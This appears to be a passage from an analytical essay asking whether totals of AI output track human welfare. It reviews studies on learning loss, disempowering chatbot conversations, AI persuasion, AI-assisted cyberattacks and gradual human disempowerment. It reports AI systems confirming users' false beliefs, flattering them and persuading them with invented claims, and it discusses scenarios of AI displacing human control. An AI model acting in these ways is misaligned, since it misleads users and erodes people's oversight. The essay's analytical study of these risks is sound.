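AI saved people about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of checking. But they missed 20% of the errors with AI, compared with 11.5% without it, and in real software one missed error can easily take more than ten minutes to deal with. The difference in missed errors may be larger for bigger programs, which are harder to understand from a quick read. However, Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

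### Getting answers and getting taught

The same pattern appears outside programming. In the second of three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved 11 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone. People who had used AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the rest. Most of the difference came from the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who never had AI.

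The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and the test came minutes later. School exams are more realistic. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarizes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 48% on practice problems but lowered them by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A tutor that guided students largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

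The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), found a benefit. Lecturers designed AI tools for their own courses, such as tutors that ask questions and simulated clients to interview, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools first. The trial covered 7,200 students and measured learning mainly with supervised paper exams. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student past about 63% of the class. The 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be small. Nearly all the courses were in applied science, technology and mathematics.

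Li and colleagues detected no change in attendance, time spent on coursework or students' satisfaction. A university that judged the tools by activity would therefore have missed the gain. Tools designed to teach don't always work, though. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a two-year trial in which students gained no more from a tutor that coached them than from ordinary practice software.

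It is also unclear how long any loss of skill lasts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* warns that the short trials don't establish lasting loss, and cites one study that found no later decline. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary programmers, but not among those who reached elite competitions. This was not an experiment, so the reason may be that people who were improving slowly turned to AI more.

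Some lost skills don't matter much. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with satellite navigation can manage without knowing how to steer by the stars. The study examines a more serious loss, that of skills people still need to understand their situation or act on what they care about.

### Letting AI decide

Sharma and colleagues had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. They call people disempowered to the extent that they do any of these. The study comes largely from Anthropic and covers the company's own product.

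Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were spying on them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like these. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

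These figures describe a risk of harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who regretted it the next day and never told Claude. The 0.048% may also include people who held the false belief long before Claude agreed with it.

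A task count would record the regretted message as a success, and users' ratings often would too. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Even conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs scored above average. Ratings fell well below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted against their values or judgement. Users therefore seem to give low ratings mainly after they have noticed the problem.

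Training models on ratings could make this worse, as happened with flattery in GPT-4o. But when Sharma and colleagues used one of the models that score answers during Claude's training to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the frequency of disempowering replies didn't change much. That training signal was at least not as bad as the raw ratings. Few people rate their conversations, and those who do may differ from other users.

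### AI as a friend

Gallup's 2026 survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). *Исследование* (Век, 2026) gives the sample size as 15,925.

The survey can't show that AI made anyone lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to look for company from AI, and some might feel worse without it. About 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of them were probably using AI in addition to friends rather than in place of them.

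Trials are better suited to measuring the effects of AI companionship because researchers randomly assign who gets it. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a discernible lasting benefit to psychological or social wellbeing. These results count against the hope that such conversations cure loneliness, but they don't show that the conversations make people lonely.

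An output count would in any case be higher for an evening with an AI friend than for one with a human friend, because only the AI chat adds to it, with thousands of tokens and perhaps several completed requests.

### Lighter work or more of it

The evidence on working life is mixed. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, some of whom got an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. In the second half of the trial, those who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or kind of tasks people did. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the tool.

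In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) report on an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. People who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without anyone asking them to. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so other changes there could explain part of the result.

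Both findings could be right. When a tool cuts the time people spend on email, how they use the freed time depends on their employer and on themselves. Suppose an employee used to finish 40 tasks in a 40-hour week and now finishes 60 in 50 hours. The task count rises by 50%, but output per hour rises by only 20%, and the employee loses ten hours of free time a week. Some people would accept that for interesting work or higher pay, but the task count would be the same even if they hated it.

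People may also like the tools themselves. Shen and Tamkin's participants found the programming easier with AI, and both groups said they enjoyed it.

### Persuasion and cyberattacks

Some tasks that AI completes are meant to change what other people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI models competed with human persuaders in written conversations. AI moved people's opinions on British policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

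In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something else, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seemed to come from volume, because it disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters'. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People could also hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, so the same method could work for a fraudster.

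Several facts make this less alarming. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later, AI's effect on people's opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the charity experiment there was no detectable effect on donations. Participants were also paid for conversations that typically lasted ten minutes or more, which most people wouldn't have with a stranger's campaign. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested a subtler approach with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Their chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

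*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that short conversations with AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Persuasion can also do good. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about 12 points after they talked with an AI instructed only to give relevant facts and counterarguments. The effect was much weaker when the AI had to persuade without evidence. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that such a warning reduced persuasion on British policy questions.

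In the formula *N* × *p* × *v*, the average worth of a task, *v*, should include the harm it does, so a successful fraud would have a negative value. A plain task count gives it the same positive value as a charity appeal. People disagree about whether successful political persuasion has positive or negative value, since it helps one party at the other's expense.

Cyberattacks are a clearer case. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would prevent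 nearly all of the ones it had seen. The warning is good evidence that such attacks have become more common, but it doesn't show how much damage they have done.

A task count can even include both an attack and its repair as gains. If an AI agent does 20 hours' worth of skilled work to break into a company, and the company's own agents do 100 hours' worth to repair the damage, the total rises by 120 task-hours even though the company is at best back where it started.

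### More expensive phones

People who never use AI can bear some of its costs. AI data centres need memory chips, which phones and computers need too. The market research company IDC says that supply agreements and orders for AI now take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% and shipments to fall about 14% in 2026, with shipments falling again in 2027.

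The 29% is a forecast for a year that hasn't quite ended, and it refers to the average price of phones sold, which can rise even if no phone becomes more expensive. If a shop sells five phones at $150 and five at $600, the average price is $375. If it then sells only one of the $150 phones but still five at $600, the average rises to $525. Something like this seems to be happening, since IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

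Economists would treat part of this as a transfer from phone buyers to chip makers, and would add that higher prices direct scarce memory to whoever will pay most for it. But a data-centre company can outbid someone who has $150 for a phone even if the phone would make a bigger difference to that person's life. A count of AI tasks includes the data centre's use of the memory but not the loss to the person who can no longer afford a phone.

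### Who gains and who loses income

AI can narrow the gap between workers or widen it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which an AI assistant helped call-centre staff resolve 15% more problems on average, and the least experienced tended to benefit most. They also cite a trial in Kenya in which advice from GPT-4 improved results for small-business owners whose businesses were already doing well and worsened them for those who were struggling.

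Neither result shows who gets the savings. If AI lets a support desk close the same 7,000 tickets with half the staff, the company could raise wages, cut prices or keep the money as profit, and the ticket count would be the same in each case.

Payroll records give some evidence that AI has reduced employment among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. They found no similar fall among older workers. They controlled for shocks that hit a whole company, but something else about those occupations could still explain part of the fall.

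The Danish records mentioned earlier may be consistent with this. Workers who adopted chatbots saw little change in earnings or hours, but those figures would largely miss people who were never hired. Both studies predate current models, so they are weak evidence about incomes in late 2026. If companies do hire fewer beginners, those who aren't hired will lose both the pay and the practice of a first job.

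The table lists what a plain count of the tasks AI completes would do in each case.

| What people value | How researchers measured it | What happens to the task count |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at one's own work | Quizzes and error-finding after using AI | Rises, even if people learn less |
| Learning from a good tutor | Supervised exams on paper | May fall, if the tutor gives hints instead of finished answers |
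| Making one's own decisions | AI classification of conversations, and users' ratings | Rises each time someone hands over a decision |
| Friendship | Survey of young people | Rises when AI replaces time with a friend |
| Manageable work and free time | Workplace trial and a study of one company | Rises if people fill the time saved with more tasks |
| Freedom from manipulation | Changes in opinions and donations | Rises, whether the claims are true or false |
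| Safety from cyberattacks | Reports from a government agency | Rises with the attack and again with the repair |
| An affordable phone | Market forecast of prices and sales | Does not change when someone goes without |
| A job and a share of the gains | Payroll and earnings records | Does not change with who gets the money |

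## Can an output total stand in for welfare?

Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year, also leaves out friendship, free time and much of what people learn. Governments have still relied on it for decades, and people in countries with a high GDP per person tend to live longer and more comfortably. If GDP is a fair guide to welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them, a total for AI output might be one too.

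### What GDP was for

GDP grew out of an estimate of national income that the US Senate requested in 1932. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), Senator Robert La Follette thought federal spending could help end the Great Depression, but the government lacked the data to decide where to spend. The economist Simon Kuznets led the work, and the resulting report, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), showed that national income had fallen by more than half.

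Kuznets warned that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". *Disaggregating growth* (Boushey and Clemens, 2018) quotes this from a section on the uses and abuses of such measurements, and Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* reproduces more of the argument. Kuznets objected to people who took a 30% fall in national income to mean a 30% fall in welfare, or who thought a country with twice the income was twice "as well off". He also thought that an exact number makes a complicated thing look simpler than it is.

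His estimate left out unpaid work within families. If two neighbours start paying each other for childcare they used to do themselves, national income rises by both fees, although the children get the same hours of care.

Economists could still use the output total to estimate how much public spending would offset a slump. If output falls by £100 billion and each extra pound of spending raises it by £2.50, the government needs to spend an extra £40 billion.

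In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi how to measure progress better. Their commission recommended reporting households' consumption and wealth as well as their income, and showing how each is distributed. It also recommended separate measures of sustainability and of such things as health, education, political voice and social ties. Boushey and Clemens illustrate the point about sustainability with two economies that each have a GDP of a trillion dollars, one running on coal and the other on renewable energy. Despite the equal GDP, the coal economy leaves its people with pollution and less coal.

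Statisticians are still working on alternatives. In May 2026 an independent group appointed by the UN secretary-general published *Counting What Counts*, which proposes 31 indicators to complement GDP, according to IISD. Keeping the indicators separate means nobody has to decide how many years of schooling are worth a year of life. But if 16 indicators rise and 15 fall, the list alone can't show whether the country is better off.

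### The case for using GDP anyway

Charles Jones and Peter Klenow did combine several aspects of life into one number, in *Beyond GDP?* (2016). They imagine someone who will live as a random member of a country's population, without knowing whether as a rich or a poor one. They then ask by what factor everyone's consumption in the United States would have to change to make a random life there as good as a random life in, say, France. In a simplified form, the answer λ is

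ln λ = *u* × (*e*_F − *e*_US) / *e*_US + ln(*c*_F / *c*_US) + (*v*_F − *v*_US) − ½(σ_F² − σ_US²)

Here *e* is life expectancy, *c* is average consumption, *v* is the value of leisure, and σ measures how unequal consumption is. The term *u* is the value of a typical year of life in France. If *u* is 5, living 1% longer is worth about as much as consuming 5% more.

Suppose a country is like the United States except that its people consume 10% less and live to 80 instead of 77. With *u* at 5, the longer lives add 0.195 and the lower consumption subtracts 0.105. The total is 0.09, so λ is about 1.09 and the country is 9% better off than the United States.

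Jones and Klenow found a correlation of 0.98 across countries between their welfare measure and GDP per person, which is probably the best evidence for using an output total as a guide to welfare. A development bank that knew only each country's GDP per person could rank most countries by welfare in roughly the right order, because people in richer countries also tend to have better medicine and live longer.

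The agreement is looser for individual countries. France had about 67% of American GDP per person but about 92% of American welfare, because the French lived longer, worked less and had less inequality. Among the countries that Jones and Klenow studied in most detail, the two figures typically differed by about a third. The correlation is so high partly because the richest countries have many times the income of the poorest, just as benchmarks agree best when the models compared were released years apart. The correlation is therefore much weaker evidence that a country is better off whenever its GDP rises by 2%.

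Jones and Klenow's measure also tracks GDP partly because consumption is a large part of it and makes up most of GDP in most countries. Tokens and task-hours have no such connection to what people consume, so the 0.98 correlation can't be assumed to hold for them. A dollar total comes closer, provided it adds up what people actually paid.

### Four ideas of a good life

Jones and Klenow assume that consumption, leisure and years of life make people better off. Philosophers disagree about whether such things are good in themselves or only as a means to something else.

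Suppose an AI system writes a wedding speech for a best man. A task count goes up by one, and if the speech would have taken him three hours, a total in task-hours goes up by three. Whether the speech makes him better off depends partly on what welfare is.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. On that view, a wedding speech written for a best man is good for him if it spares him a week of dread, and good for the guests if they laugh. An output total can track pleasure indirectly when the output is something like a better painkiller. But the total includes a task whether the result delights people or upsets them, and to find out which, researchers have to ask them how they feel.

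The philosopher Robert Nozick tested hedonism in 1974 with an imaginary machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests they care about more than how life feels. But part of their reluctance may be a dislike of change, because many people chose to stay when Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked them to imagine they were already in such a machine.

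Others hold that people's lives go well when they get what they want. This view gives the most support to using totals in money, since someone who pays for a thing presumably wants it, and consumer surplus is meant to measure how much. But as with cheap phones, the highest bidder isn't always the person who wants something most. People also want things because of false beliefs, so many philosophers count only the preferences someone would have if well informed. Sales records don't show those preferences, or whether the best man wanted to give a good speech or to write one.

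AI adds a difficulty here because it can change what people want. If a chatbot convinces users that they need more conversations with it and then provides them, both AI output and the number of satisfied preferences rise. Without some standard other than the users' present preferences, it is hard to say whether they are better off.

A third view is that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Lists of these goods usually include knowledge, friendship, health and achievement. AI output can contribute a great deal to health and to what humanity knows. It contributes less to goods that people have to bring about themselves. If AI helps write a best man's speech, the wedding guests still get a good speech, but he can claim it as an achievement only if he did a fair share of the work. Critics ask who is entitled to write the list, and the same question applies to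 choosing the tasks in a capability index.

Amartya Sen, one of the three economists on Sarkozy's commission, judges welfare by what people are able to do and be, such as eating well, moving about freely or taking part in public life. Sen uses "capability" to mean the range of these things that a person could really choose, not a model's performance on tests. A person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but still has the option to eat.

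The same goods can also give different people different options. A bicycle lets someone who can ride it on passable roads travel farther, but does nothing for someone who can't. An AI legal assistant may give two tenants equally good advice, but the advice is of little use to the one who can't take a day off work to go to court. An output total would count the two answers equally. The AI-written speech may let a best man with severe dyslexia do something he couldn't do before.

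Sen's approach is the hardest to reconcile with an output total, because an option can be valuable even if nobody takes it. A worker who could afford to leave a bad employer is freer than one who couldn't, even if both stay, but that extra freedom adds no task to the total.

### Who gets the output

An output total is the same however the output is distributed. Boushey and Clemens cite estimates that average pretax income in the United States grew by 61% between 1980 and 2014, while the income of the top 1% grew by 204%. That group's share of all income rose to about 1.9 times its 1980 level. If the group began with a tenth of all income, everyone else's income grew by about 45%, below the 61% average.

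Most economists assume that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The inequality term in Jones and Klenow's formula follows from this assumption. Suppose AI raises average consumption by 10% but also raises σ from 0.6 to 0.75. If consumption follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of people consume between 55% and 182% of the median when σ is 0.6, and between 47% and 212% when it is 0.75. The higher average adds 0.095 to ln λ, and the wider spread subtracts 0.101. By this measure, the random person is slightly worse off even though the country produces more.

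The formula still adds up welfare without regard to who has it. Some philosophers think a gain of the same size matters more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. Others would let no one fall below a decent minimum, however much everyone else gained. A statistician can build either view into a total with weights or a floor, but doing so takes a moral judgement.

One reply is that growth gives the winners enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This is a good argument for growth when the winners do pay. But an output total rises by the same amount whether or not they pay, so whether growth helps everyone depends on who can make the winners compensate the losers.

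### When output no longer needs people

For most of modern history, workers could put pressure on employers and governments because both needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this source of influence without any AI system seizing power.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but it also happens because these systems depend on them. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and pay for work has been around 60% for over a century, so companies have had to sell things people want and pay people to help make them. Governments have provided schools and political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even harmful ideologies had a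 limit, since an ideology that destroys its believers tends to die out with them.

If AI does most of the work, this dependence weakens. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose business to faster rivals, and governments may fear falling behind other countries. A young person who expects AI to take over a profession has less reason to train for it, which speeds up the change. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to cause losses in another. For example, a company that earns more by replacing its staff can spend some of the money lobbying against rules that would protect workers.

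They distinguish two outcomes, which the table illustrates with invented figures. Under relative disempowerment, people are richer than before but control a shrinking share of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
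| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Household consumption | 70 | 140 | 35 |
| Households' share | 70% | 14% | 1.75% |

Output doubles from the second column to the third, but people's consumption falls by three-quarters. Jones and Klenow's measure would reflect this loss because it uses consumption instead of output. But it would show only an improvement from today to the second column, because people consume twice as much, even though they have a much smaller say in what the economy produces.

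A count of AI tasks could be even more misleading than GDP. To avoid double counting, GDP leaves out most of what businesses sell to one another as inputs, whereas a task count includes every report one AI system writes for another. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by the blogger Scott Alexander in which automated companies form self-sufficient parts of the economy. Such companies could complete any number of tasks for one another without serving any people.

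Wages might give little warning. In a simplified model in the paper, they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

The best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which rely on oil or other resource revenue instead of taxing their citizens. A government that doesn't need taxes can more easily ignore its citizens, and can use the resource revenue to keep the elite and the army loyal. Norway has stayed democratic despite large oil revenues, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens and needs their labour. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall, though it is a less useful guide to what happens when a government no longer needs workers.

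Pensioners are a better counterexample. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, in part because they vote. So people can keep influence without being productive, although pensioners live among workers who pay the taxes and expect to retire one day.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios on other grounds, arguing that they combine gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted AI progress. This is a weakness, because people losing their jobs and incomes would probably demand restrictions while they still had power, and investors might pull back if customers had less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that competition between companies and between countries makes restrictions hard to keep. Their argument gives good reason to think the link between output and welfare could weaken, but it doesn't establish how likely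 that is or how soon it would happen.

### Owning, taxing and voting

People who lose their wages could live on the profits of AI if they owned shares in it. At a 4% return, an income of $30,000 a year requires $750,000 of capital, far more than most people have. Governments would therefore have to give citizens shares or build up a public fund for them.

People who own capital may still lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats mostly owned land, while a modern fund can buy shares in new companies as they grow. But shareholders also need courts to enforce their rights, and the state that runs those courts may no longer depend on shareholders.

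Governments could instead tax AI revenue, pay everyone an income and subsidize work in which people should keep a role, which would deal directly with poverty. Kulveit and colleagues object that this approach shifts the burden to the state. Citizens would lose some of the influence they have as taxpayers, and the government would gain power over them because they would live on its payments. A constitutional right to the payment would be harder to take away than a benefit that ministers set each year, though someone would still have to enforce it. A country that taxed AI heavily might also lose business to one that didn't.

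Both remedies therefore depend on people keeping control of the state. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They warn that more direct democracy could leave governments more exposed to AI systems that shape public opinion. They also expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries would have strong reasons to get around them.

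These remedies are probably easier to adopt early, while workers can still strike and their taxes still fund the government, because both give them power to demand shares and rights. To see whether workers are losing that power, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, along with the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A rising AI total would then be a reason to check who still had control, even in a year when incomes were growing.

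### Is more intelligence good in itself?

Everything so far assumes that AI output matters because of what it does for people, but some advocates of rapid AI development reject that assumption. Effective accelerationism, a movement that Guillaume Verdon and others started online in 2022, sees the universe as heading toward greater intelligence and energy use, and its founders said they had no special loyalty to biological life. Other accelerationists still appeal to human welfare. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) mostly argues that technology makes people's lives better.

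Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has made the best-known case for accepting AI as humanity's successor. In a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, and a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that people will figure out how intelligence works and build systems more intelligent than themselves, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. He also thinks people could take pride in this, as parents do in their children, because designed minds would be a major new stage in the history of the universe.

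Sutton's first argument is a prediction. Even if it is right, that doesn't make succession good, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't make death good. The comparison with children is more persuasive. Few parents would want their children to stay less capable than themselves forever, and it would be a prejudice to value a mind less only because it runs on silicon. But parents are usually proud of children who have good lives and treat others decently, and they would feel differently about a brilliant child who threw them out of their home.

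The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, more intelligence can make things worse, since a clever torturer can do more harm than a stupid one. A defender could answer that understanding is good in itself and that only the cruelty is bad. That answer is coherent, but a defender who gives it concedes that the amount of intelligence doesn't determine whether an outcome is good overall.

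In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society in which intelligence is almost completely separated from welfare. It has astonishing technology and economic growth but no conscious beings left, and he compared it to a Disneyland without children. Competition could produce such a society if conscious minds turned out to be less efficient than machines without experiences.

An output total could be higher than ever in that society, yet nobody would feel pleasure, make friends or have any options in Sen's sense. Preferences are the only doubtful case, because some philosophers think a machine can want things without being conscious. Someone who values intelligence for its own sake can still call the society good. Similarly, G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world is better than an ugly one even if nobody ever sees either. Most people find that hard to accept, and anyone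 who thinks the society would need consciousness to be valuable does not value intelligence alone.

"Useful intelligence" is even harder to defend as what has value in that society. In the formula *N* × *p* × *v*, *v* is what a completed task is worth, and the society has no one, such as a support desk's customers, to whom it could be worth anything.

### If the machines have welfare

Bostrom's society is empty only if its machines feel nothing. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests that matter morally. There is no accepted test for either. A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to write from human text and developers can train it to describe itself as happy, sad or neither. If regulators required contented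 models, a developer could meet the rule by training a model to say it is content.

If some systems do have welfare, Sutton's view becomes easier to defend, since a successor could have a life worth living. An output total would still be the wrong measure of their welfare. Historians' estimates of American output before the Civil War include cotton that enslaved people picked, and a bale counts the same whoever picked it and under whatever conditions. Likewise, a data centre's count of completed tasks would be the same whether its systems enjoyed the work, suffered from it or felt nothing.

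Maximizing total welfare could harm people even if the machines' welfare were measured accurately. Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), consider digital minds that get far more welfare than people do from the same resources. Suppose such a mind gets a thousand times as much from each kilowatt-hour as a person does, however many it already has. The total is then largest when the mind gets all the electricity, including what people need to heat their homes. Someone who thinks people have a right to that heat has to reject maximizing the total.
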